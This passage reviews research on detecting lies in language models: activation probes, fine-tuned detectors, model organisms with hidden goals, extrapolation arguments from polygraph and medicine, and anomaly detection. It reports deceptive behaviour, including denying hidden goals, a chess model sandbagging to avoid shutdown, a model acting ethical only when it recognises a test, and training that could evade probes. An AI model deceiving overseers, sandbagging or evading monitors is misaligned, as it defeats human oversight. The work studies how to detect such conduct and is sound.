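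The organisms' lies differed from the prompted lies in topic, and the instruction to lie was in the weights instead of the prompt. To separate these two changes, Cooney and colleagues put the original gender-secret instructions back into the prompt of an ordinary Qwen model. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions stayed near chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they failed on this kind of lie whether the instruction was in the prompt or the weights. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that moving the lie into the weights caused its drop. This test separates the two kinds of shift more cleanly than any other in these studies, but it covers only one hidden behaviour and one base model.

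The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that showed in the reasoning. Its results on prompted lies also depended on having reasoning to read. It scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6 and 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason before it answers.

### Training on half the kinds of lie

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, rather than fitting a probe to activations. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess model is told that it will be shut down if it plays too well, and it picks a bad move. In another, a star marks one option in a multiple-choice question, and the model chooses that option and justifies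 its choice without mentioning the star.

They trained on half the lie types and tested on the other half. On the types in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither further training nor adding more types of lie to the training data closed the gap.

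Detectors transferred between lies that resembled each other on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters also worked on the chess lies, in which a model also pretends to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play, and hardly any detectors trained on other lies worked on sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues think that each detector learned surface features of its setting, such as agreement with the user or a denial of ability. If every denial of ability in the training data is a lie, a detector can't learn from that data to distinguish lying from denying an ability. Jayabahu isolated this perfect aliasing in a game.

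The failure may have other causes. A model that chose the starred option may not know that the star influenced it, in which case its explanation is a sincere mistake rather than a lie. The labels were also unreliable. A second pass by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, and 46% in the setting where a model judges its own earlier messages. Larger models needed no fine-tuning for these lies. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked. Models of all sizes did better when the question was whether another AI had lied.

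### Hidden goals and a much larger training set

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, in which the context shows whether the last statement is false. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The collection crosses the two answers in every combination:

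| First answer | Reply to the question | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | Honest |
| Honest | "No" | Lie |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Lie |
| Deceptive | "No" | Honest |

Neither the first answer nor the reply alone predicts the label. As in the earlier discussion of t and a, no weighted sum of the two can capture this pattern. A linear probe that succeeds here must use something the model computes from both. That could be a signal of lying, or it could be the low probability the model assigns to the reply the researchers wrote for it.

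The most important tests used lies that the context doesn't reveal. On the questions with misleading hints, the best probes had near-perfect AUROCs on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. They did equally well on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This second test was easier than it looks because it used only answers that a judge found clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of all answers. On the smallest models, some probes flagged most honest answers at their preset thresholds.

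For hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and the Bird Labs model. They removed the models' written reasoning and asked "Did you respond truthfully?" after each denial. The table compares their most elaborate probe with a self-report measure, which is the probability the model gives to "No" relative to "Yes" after that question.

| Organism's hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Lies the probe caught at 2% false alarms | Self-report AUROC |
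|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% | 0.99 |
| Favours animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
| Underperforms at mathematics | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |
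| Median | 0.91 | 40% | 0.91 |

The 99.7% in the paper's summary is the best of these eight results. It is still remarkable, because the probe was trained on lies that were obvious from the text and then distinguished two denials that no reader could tell apart. But the median probe missed 60% of the lies at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and it did no better than measuring how likely the model was to vouch for its answer when asked. Auditors shouldn't rely on that measure either, since training a model to maintain its denials under questioning would presumably make self-report less reliable.

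The weakest result was on the mathematics organism, possibly because, as mentioned earlier, it doesn't believe it has the goal it denies. Adding an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93, and raised it on the other seven organisms too. An auditor can add such an example only if they already suspect a particular behaviour, so the method doesn't help someone searching for a goal that nobody has thought of.

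### The same organisms, two different results

Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues called their probes highly effective in the same setting and compared their method point by point with the Did-You-Lie probe.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
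| Organisms | Seven types, averaged over Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | The same seven types, on Qwen 3.6 only |
| Training data | Each organism's own answers about cities, followed by "did you lie?" | 163,016 transcripts, mostly written by other models |
| Probe | One layer, one token | A small transformer over six layers and every token of the last exchange |
| Input | The yes-or-no answer to an added question | The denial itself, with the reasoning in view |
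| Honest answers | Replies to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | True denials of goals that belong to other organisms |
| Median AUROC | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The probe's design explains much of the 0.19 gap. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept their own training data but used a linear probe on a single layer, the median fell to between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. They estimate that design accounts for 0.09 of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst. That leaves at most about 0.11 for everything else, including the training data, the questions and the choice of honest answers, and they haven't measured these effects separately. The size and variety of the training data is the most conspicuous difference between the two studies, but it may have contributed very little.

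The reasoning also matters because it states the hidden goal outright. Without the reasoning, but with the added question about truthfulness, the median for these seven organisms is 0.90. The transformer's elaborate design also no longer helped much. Its median for all eight organisms was 0.91, compared with 0.90 from averaging simple linear probes over several layers. This may be because the added question makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, where a simple probe can detect it.

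Both studies could be right, because they use different standards. Cooney and colleagues judge detectors by the strong hope. A probe that misses more than half of the lies can't meet that standard, even if it ranks most of them correctly.

### One direction or several

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether all lies share one internal direction, which would let a probe trained on a few kinds detect the rest. They used Llama 3.3 70B and true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type generally worked on the others and on some earlier tests of deception, such as insider trading. The probes failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match what a self-described expert believes (AUROC about 0.55). They also failed when the prompt told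 the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations.

Yet a single linear probe trained on all the types together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions exist at every level of generality, and that training on one type usually finds a mixture of general and specific ones.

However, a probe can detect every type of lie in its training data even if the types share no signal. Suppose a model has a separate signal for each of three kinds of lie. Honest statements sit at (0, 0, 0), and the lies at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A probe trained on the first two kinds could use the direction (1, 1, 0), which separates both perfectly from honest statements but gives the third kind the same score as an honest statement. Adding the third kind to the training data would fix this, but a fourth kind with its own signal would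 still go undetected. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and warn that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

They also looked for a way to predict when a probe will transfer. The usual measure of similarity between two probes is the cosine of the angle between their directions, but this counts every dimension equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data:

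similarity = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / ( √(w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) · √(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂) )

Two probes with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted similarity is (100 − 1)/101, or 0.98, and the probes would give nearly the same scores. In the experiments, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

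This result is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and computing it requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie. An auditor who has the labelled examples to train that probe could test the old one on them directly.

Steering gave another reason for caution about the general direction. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general one reduced it. The effects were small, and the questions tested recall rather than lying, but the results fit the possibility that a probe can find a broad truth signal that the model doesn't use. Further training can also shift a probe's readings, as when chat training moved sycophantic lies farther from other falsehoods.

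The best comparison for actual lies is between those a model tells on instruction and those it tells because the situation rewards them. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, collected both from Llama 3.1 70B. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for made-up claims and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. So the two kinds overlap, but far from completely.

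Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.999, than probes trained on instructed deception did to spontaneous deception, where the best result was 0.918. Most published probes are trained on instructed lies, the direction that transferred less well. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave fainter traces, so a probe trained on it learns something more general. The difference may also come from the labels, since a judge labelled each spontaneous response, while the prompt alone determined the labels of the instructed ones.

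Steering showed roughly the opposite pattern. Adding the direction from instructed lies to prompts that only rewarded deception raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the direction from spontaneous lies raised it to 46. This partly supplies the missing experiment, in which researchers add a signal and an honest model starts to lie, but these prompts already gave the model a reason to deceive. The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, where probes could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604), so the best place to intervene was not the best place to monitor. *Rift* (2026) reports a starker split between detection and steering in a small Qwen model, where adding a direction that separated lies from honest answers never produced a specific false answer in eight attempts.

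In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared a universal probe with probes chosen for each dataset. They tested Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets drawn from Liars' Bench and from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' study. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing a different probe for each dataset reached 0.797. But they chose each dataset's probe from many candidates by its results on the test data, so the 0.797 partly reflects luck. An operator would also have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception matters most and building a probe for it.

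### How far breadth went

The evidence that variety itself helps is weaker than the headline results suggest. Hopkins and colleagues found that training on a mix of lie types did not improve performance on new lies. When Cooney and colleagues retrained the instruction-pair probe on the more varied contrasts from Natarajan's group, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Al Zami and colleagues got better results with Llama, where a probe trained on all the other datasets together averaged about 0.92 on new ones, but only when they excluded denied knowledge. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the effect of variety only on agents carrying out hidden side tasks, where their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. Adding transcripts kept improving results, but drawing the same number from more families changed little.

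Training on broad data produced a probe that generalizes from lies anyone can check to some lies that nobody can check from the text. This did not require knowing how the model produces a lie, but without that knowledge, nobody can explain why the same method works almost perfectly on Bird Labs and catches only 17% of the self-promoting model organism's lies.

The tests also leave out most of the cases that worry auditors. In both studies, every hidden-goal lie came from a model organism whose reasoning stated the goal, so the detectors remain untested on models that never state their goals, even in their reasoning. Cooney and colleagues trained their organisms to imitate a prompted model, and they acknowledge that lying could look different internally if it arose another way. None of these studies trained a model to evade the detector, though a developer who penalised a model whenever a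 probe fired would be doing so.

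## What knowledge of a mechanism adds when conditions change

Nobody can test a monitor on lies that haven't been collected. Trusting it on those lies requires another reason, and the one people usually offer is knowledge of how lying works in the model. People had the same argument about the polygraph long before language models existed.

### The polygraph and its missing theory

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions. In one common format, the examiner compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as a stolen file. Comparison questions are awkward for almost anyone, such as whether they ever stole from someone who trusted them. In theory, a guilty person reacts more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person does not.

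The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for using the polygraph to screen US government employees. The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It concluded that the test does much better than chance on people who resemble those in the studies and have no training in countermeasures. But it would not extend this result to screening for spies.

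One reason was that spies are rare, so even a good test would either fail many loyal employees or miss most of the spies. The committee imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees and a test with an AUROC of 0.90, which is better than the evidence supported. A threshold that catches 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees, and one that fails only 39 loyal employees would catch just 2 spies.

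The other reason applies directly to honesty monitors. Spies and terrorists have never taken part in systematic tests and can't easily be made to. A good result with mock crimes shows that the polygraph works for similar people in similar situations. The National Research Council therefore held that confidence in untried settings also requires an empirically supported theory of the mechanisms connecting test results to deception.

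Such a theory would have to support the claims that lying on the relevant questions causes a distinctive psychological state, that the state has bodily effects, and that the instrument and the scoring pick out those effects. Researchers disagreed even about the first claim. William Marston, who studied blood pressure during deception in 1917, thought the state was fear, while others proposed general arousal or a conflict between the habit of answering honestly and the motive to deny. The conflict theory does not easily explain why people react to questions they do not answer aloud. Fear also occurs without deception. The committee cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

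With a good theory, examiners could also judge how freely they may reword a question, and researchers could judge which countermeasures to worry about and when they are unlikely to learn anything from more experiments.

The polygraph case closely parallels that of AI monitors, since a lie told on instruction resembles a mock crime, and the capable model with bad aims that worries Cooney and colleagues resembles the spy. But researchers can read and change a network's activations directly, whereas a polygraph records only remote effects of brain activity, so a theory of lying may be easier to develop for models than for people. The committee's argument shows that accuracy data are not enough for untried settings, but not that a theory developed in one setting will hold in another.

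### Invariance

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold as other things change. Its domain of invariance is the range of changes under which it would hold. Woodward distinguishes changes in background conditions, which the generalisation doesn't mention, from interventions on the variables it does mention.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, holds under many background changes and many interventions. If someone doubles the absolute temperature of a gas at fixed volume, the pressure doubles, whatever the colour of the container. The link between a falling barometer and a storm also holds under many background changes, but it breaks under interventions such as nailing the needle in place. Because every regularity, however accidental, holds under some background changes, Woodward requires a generalisation to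 be invariant under at least some interventions before it can explain anything.

A monitor has to warn of lies but does not have to explain them, just as a barometer can warn of storms without causing them. An operator therefore mainly needs the relation between the monitor's signal and lying to be invariant, meaning that it holds when background conditions change. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward's short essay on The Brains Blog, stresses that invariance comes in degrees. A shot through the heart at close range kills in almost any circumstances, but where a sheet of paper lands after falling from a tall building depends on the wind and the traffic. More invariant relations are more "exportable" to new situations.

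Knowing the mechanism behind a correlation can reveal where the correlation will break. Someone who has used a barometer only at sea level, but knows that it responds to air pressure and that pressure falls with height, can work out that carrying it 200 metres uphill will lower the reading by about 24 hectopascals. At sea level, a drop that large could mean a storm. They can correct for the height without ever having seen a storm in the hills, though they have to assume that storms there also come with falling pressure.

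An intervention can make a monitor unreliable by acting on the signal it reads. For example, if developers penalise a model for high lie scores, training could lower the scores while the model goes on lying.

### The extrapolator's circle

The assumption about storms in the hills is where arguments from mechanisms get into difficulty. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes three ways in which two settings can differ. The variables can take different values, they can have effects of different strengths, or the mechanism can have a different structure. A simplified version of Khosrowi's equation, applied here to a lie probe, shows why the second and third are harder to deal with. Suppose that lying raises the probe's score by

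rise = b + g·W

where W is 1 if the prompt asks for the lie and 0 if it doesn't. If b is 1 and g is 4, an instructed lie raises the score by 5 and an uninstructed lie raises it by 1. An auditor who knows these numbers can lower the threshold for a model that lies without instructions. But this works only if b is the same in the new model. If b is 0 there, an uninstructed lie leaves the score unchanged and no threshold will help. To estimate b, the auditor would need examples of the new model's uninstructed lies, and with those examples there would be no need to extrapolate.

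Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott poses the problem by asking what justifies the extrapolation if researchers haven't tested the target, and why they needed the other system if they have.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in a system they can study freely, such as a rat. They then compare it with the target's mechanism only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Ideally they choose a bottleneck, a late stage through which every influence on the outcome must pass. If the cause still affects the bottleneck in the target, any differences at earlier stages can't have blocked the cause's influence.

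Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but rarely does so in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many carried hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer. Toxicologists found that the first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice neutralised the toxin very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The metabolic product bound to DNA in rat liver cells and led to a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells grown in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat was the better guide to humans, although nobody had traced the whole process in a person.

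Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that the circle remains, because the comparison relied on studies of human metabolism and human cells, which in their view made the rodent studies redundant. This seems too strong, since the human cells showed a mutation, not a tumour, and the rat studies linked the toxin to cancer. Partial knowledge of the target, combined with animal studies, can therefore support a conclusion that it couldn't support alone.

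Their objection to bottlenecks is harder to answer. Researchers can't easily tell whether an intervention also acts through a mechanism that bypasses the bottleneck. Extra heartbeats after a heart attack seemed to lead to fatal rhythms, so doctors once expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to prevent sudden death. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took encainide or flecainide died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs set off a harmful mechanism that nobody had suspected.

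Khosrowi adds that the aflatoxin case was unusually favourable, because both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans. The task was to attribute an observed effect to its cause, whereas policymakers more often have to predict the effect of something new. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria where people hang them over beds, but some communities use them for fishing. Data from a place where nobody has received a net can't show how people there would use one, because there is no variation in use to study.

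An auditor examining a model that nobody has caught lying is in the second position. For such cases, Khosrowi suggests testing one part of the mechanism in the target, for example by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide. Similarly, an auditor can have the new model tell harmless lies and check whether the signal behaves as it did in the old one. Khosrowi also suggests asking people how they would use the nets, but warns that they may have reasons to misreport. An auditor can't rely on asking the model about its own behavior, because the model is suspected of lying.

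### Better at warning than at reassuring

Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) argue in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that knowledge of mechanisms counts against an extrapolation much more reliably than it supports one. To support an extrapolation, researchers have to compare most of the stages at which the two settings might differ and rule out other mechanisms that mask the effect. For example, exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who can eat freely may get hungrier and gain it. To block an extrapolation, researchers need only one relevant difference. The extrapolation could then hold only if an unnoticed mechanism cancelled that difference exactly, which is unlikely in a complicated system.

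The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and liver function declines with age. A nutrition programme that had succeeded in Tamil Nadu failed in Bangladesh. It taught mothers about food, but in Bangladesh men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. Knowing either mechanism would have justified a warning, but would not have shown that the drug or the programme was sure to work under other conditions.

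Pérez-González and Iranzo also deny that evidence of mechanisms is indispensable, so they disagree with the National Research Council. They point out that trials can look for differences between subgroups statistically, and that findings about mechanisms come from artificial conditions too. Comparing subgroups works when researchers can sample the people they care about. But the Council was concerned with a group that researchers can't sample, and auditors of hidden goals have the same problem.

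### What a monitor needs from its signal

The following argument applies these ideas to honesty monitors. It is not an experimental result, and neither Woodward nor Steel makes it.

A monitor works on a new kind of case if lies still raise its signal and honest statements still leave it low. The link between the signal and lying is then stable. This link can fail because the model lies by an alternative route that doesn't raise the signal, or because something other than lying raises it.

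Suppose a monitor flags 95% of lies that take the usual route and 2% of lies that take another. It flags 1% of ordinary honest replies and 90% of replies in fiction and role-play, which the usual definition of lying excludes. If r is the share of lies that take the usual route and q is the share of non-lies that are fiction or role-play, then

lies flagged = 0.95·r + 0.02·(1 − r)

false alarms = 0.90·q + 0.01·(1 − q)

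| Setting | r | q | Lies flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 100% | 0% | 95% | 1% |
| Many lies take another route | 40% | 0% | 39.2% | 1% |
| Some users want fiction | 100% | 10% | 95% | 9.9% |
| Both changes | 40% | 10% | 39.2% | 9.9% |

Only the mix of cases differs across the four rows. The probe, the part of the network it reads, and whether that part helps to produce lies all stay the same.

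So a signal can have a stable link to lying without being a component of its mechanism. Suppose a model compares what it asserts with what it represents as true, but no later layer uses the resulting signal. Removing this signal wouldn't stop a lie and adding it wouldn't cause one, so it would fail two of Craver and colleagues' conditions. But if it accompanied every lie and nothing else, a monitor that read it would catch every lie without false alarms. Brain scanners similarly rely on blood flow. Steering and detection may require different properties in a signal, which would help explain Luikham's finding that the best place to steer a model was not the best place to detect deception.

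Further training could remove a by-product of lying without changing what the model says, because nothing in the model depends on it. Training that removed a component of the lying would also change the lying, unless the model found another way to lie. A signal that the model uses is therefore somewhat safer to rely on when the model changes, and this may be the best reason for an auditor to care whether the model uses it.

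Yet a component can lack a stable link to lying. The attention heads that Huan and colleagues removed contribute to lying on instruction, but the Bird Labs model may lie without using them. Some part of the model might also help it say something other than what it recalls as true. That part would contribute to lies, but it would also be active when a user asked for a story or an actor's line, where Gupta and colleagues found that deception probes raise many false alarms. Tests for components don't cover either problem, because they measure only what a part does in the cases tested. Baumgartner and Casini's part P passed them even though it never carried influence from input to output.

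A bottleneck, meaning a state that every lie must pass through, would secure the first half of the link. Whether the definition of a knowing falsehood provides one depends on what counts as a belief. If taking a statement to be false means that some state in the model carries this information while it lies, a monitor could compare that state with what the model asserts. But by Hollinsworth and colleagues' standard, a model can believe something because it would say so under neutral questioning, which doesn't require it to recall the fact while it is lying. If it goes straight to "Sydney" without recalling "Canberra", as in the earlier example, the lie bypasses the supposed bottleneck.

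To conclude from the mechanism that the link between the signal and lying is stable, a researcher would need to know what else can raise the signal and whether any lie can arise without it. Both are part of a circuit account. Showing that no lie can arise without the signal means ruling out every other route, which is hard even in one model. If ablating the signal stops all the lies in a test, that is some evidence that those lies had no other route, but the model may use a backup in other circumstances. The circularity returns with a new model, because the route that matters may be one that the model uses only for lies nobody has seen.

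The asymmetry that Pérez-González and Iranzo describe makes partial knowledge more promising than this suggests. An auditor who learns that a probe reads information from the word "lie" has good reason not to rely on the probe for a model with a hidden goal, even without labelled lies from that model. Likewise, an operator who finds one innocent trigger, such as fiction, knows where false alarms will come from.

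### When the account of the mechanism fails too

The argument so far assumes that researchers understand the mechanism correctly. But their accounts are also based on particular data, and may be inaccurate for other data.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with small language models trained on strings of brackets. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and learned from 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most ten deep. Their task was to predict closing brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is ")". The models appeared to use an algorithm already described for this task, in which the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is and the second uses that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket.

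Interpretability researchers often simplify a model's activations before studying them. Friedman and colleagues did this to the second attention layer, then tested whether the simplified model still behaved like the original. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which the layer's vectors varied most in a sample of 1,000 training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions. A researcher who trusted the simplification would have underestimated what the original model could do.

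Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. The trained model's second layer puts almost all its attention on one earlier bracket, so the researchers made it attend to that bracket alone. The simplified model closely matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified model, which was closer to the textbook algorithm, did slightly better.

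The first failure occurred because the method discards directions that hardly vary in the sample, even though new cases may depend on them. Friedman and colleagues also trained larger models to predict the next character in Java code and tested them on other programming languages. The simplified versions were again less faithful on the other languages, especially where the prediction required using one feature precisely, as in matching brackets. The gap was smaller where many local clues supported the same answer. It is unclear which of these cases lying resembles, though a denial that depends on one hidden fact about the model seems closer to bracket matching.

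More than one explanation can also fit all the data. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they started from algorithms instead of circuits, several algorithms matched a network under causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

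A small example shows why this matters for new cases. Let t be how strongly a model takes a claim to be true and a how strongly it asserts the claim, both now on a scale from 0 to 1. Let [x] stand for x if x is positive and for 0 otherwise, an operation that many neural networks use. Here are two possible accounts of how a network computes a lie signal:

Account 1: [t − a] + [a − t]

Account 2: [t + a] − 2·[t + a − 1]

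| Case | t | a | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts a truth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Denies a truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asserts a falsehood | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denies a falsehood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsure, and says so | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The two accounts make the same predictions for every clear case but opposite predictions for an honest expression of doubt. In this example, a researcher could decide between them by looking at the intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues' results are more troubling because ambiguity remained even after tests of that kind.

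Published studies have also produced rival accounts. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two studies of networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. Explanations can also take forms other than circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how researchers in the 1990s explained recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time, as machines that move between a limited number of states.

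Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend preferring explanations that successfully predict data nobody had when the explanation was made, a virtue they call fruitfulness. They measure it as P(x | E), the probability that explanation E assigns to the new data x. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that changing them slightly to fit awkward results would make them less accurate or more complicated.

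By these standards, an account of a mechanism needs testing under changed conditions just as a probe does, and can't replace such tests. Its advantage is that it also predicts what happens inside the model, which researchers can check without knowing whether a statement is a lie. A probe predicts only whether the statement is a lie, so checking it requires that knowledge. In the bracket model, researchers could check whether the second layer still attends to the right bracket at a depth of eleven. For lying, they could check whether the signal still depends on the same earlier features when the model discusses a subject on which nobody knows if it is honest. A failed check would warn them before they knew of any error.

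### Flagging unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use this advantage without first establishing what lying looks like inside a model. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed it in a 2022 article, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers collect cases in which they trust a model's behaviour and characterise how the model produces its outputs in those cases. They then flag any later output that the model seems to produce in a different way.

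The standard illustration is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. In the trusted cases, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If someone puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the picture stays the same but has a different cause. A successful detector would raise an alarm at that difference, without having any concept of photographs or theft. For an honesty monitor, the equivalent would be a denial that reads like all the others but was produced in an unusual way.

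The simplest detectors look only for unusual activations. They take the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations in trusted cases, and score a new vector h by its Mahalanobis distance d from the average:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Suppose two uncorrelated activations have averages of 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. A new case at (10, 0) has a d² of 1, which is unremarkable. A case at (0, 4) is closer to the average in ordinary distance but has a d² of 16, because the second activation hardly ever moves that far. The detector needs no examples of lies, but a new topic or language can also produce unusual activations, so the score doesn't distinguish unusual reasons from unusual subjects.

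In Christiano's more ambitious version, researchers would look for an explanation of the model's behaviour in the trusted cases, then check whether it also covers the new output. If the new output depends on some part of the network that contributes nothing to the trusted behaviour, the output is anomalous. This would catch a lie that takes an alternative route, which an ordinary probe misses, but not a lie that the model also tells in the trusted cases, because that lie is part of normal behaviour. The ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found is also a problem here, since two explanations that fit the trusted cases equally well may lead to different conclusions about whether a new output is normal.

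Tests so far have mostly used the simpler kind of detector. In a 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose tried many versions on models like those of Mallen and colleagues, which make errors only for Bob. Some detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might be good enough for low-stakes use, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. Cooney and colleagues' 2026 comparison of four lie detectors on models with hidden behaviours didn't include an anomaly detector, although a method that needs no labelled examples would be most useful for detecting the lies of such models.

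## Whether validation can stand in for understanding

If an explanation of a mechanism needs testing just as a probe does, researchers might do better to skip the explanation and test the probe directly. People trust many detectors on their record alone. Customs officers rely on a sniffer dog without knowing how it recognizes the smell of drugs. They test the dog by hiding drugs in some suitcases and counting how many it finds and how often it stops at a clean one, and they keep counting once the dog is at work. People might come to trust an honesty monitor in the same way.

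### The pragmatic position

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that this goal still seems far out of reach, and that the team doesn't think it is necessary for making AI safe. The team now picks a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a goal they can't measure directly, and tries the simplest methods first.

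*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the change with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers didn't need to know how the model recognises a test to counteract this. They subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the activations, and misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%.

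The DeepMind team cautions in a footnote that the direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself could have caused the bad behaviour. The team doubts this but considers it important to check. Checking it means finding out what else the direction does in the model, so even this success leaves a small question about mechanism.

Their most relevant evidence is about distribution shift. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can recognise what each feature means. The team had predicted that a probe built on such features would work better on new kinds of data than an ordinary probe, but it generally didn't. This counts against the idea that a monitor becomes robust once people can read its inputs. It is weaker evidence about the value of a circuit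 account, because someone who can name a feature may still not know how the model computes it or what it affects.

Probes are also cheap to run, whereas using a second language model as a monitor can double the cost of running a system, as *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) notes. Nanda, now "a big convert to probes", told 80,000 Hours that they are boring but work.

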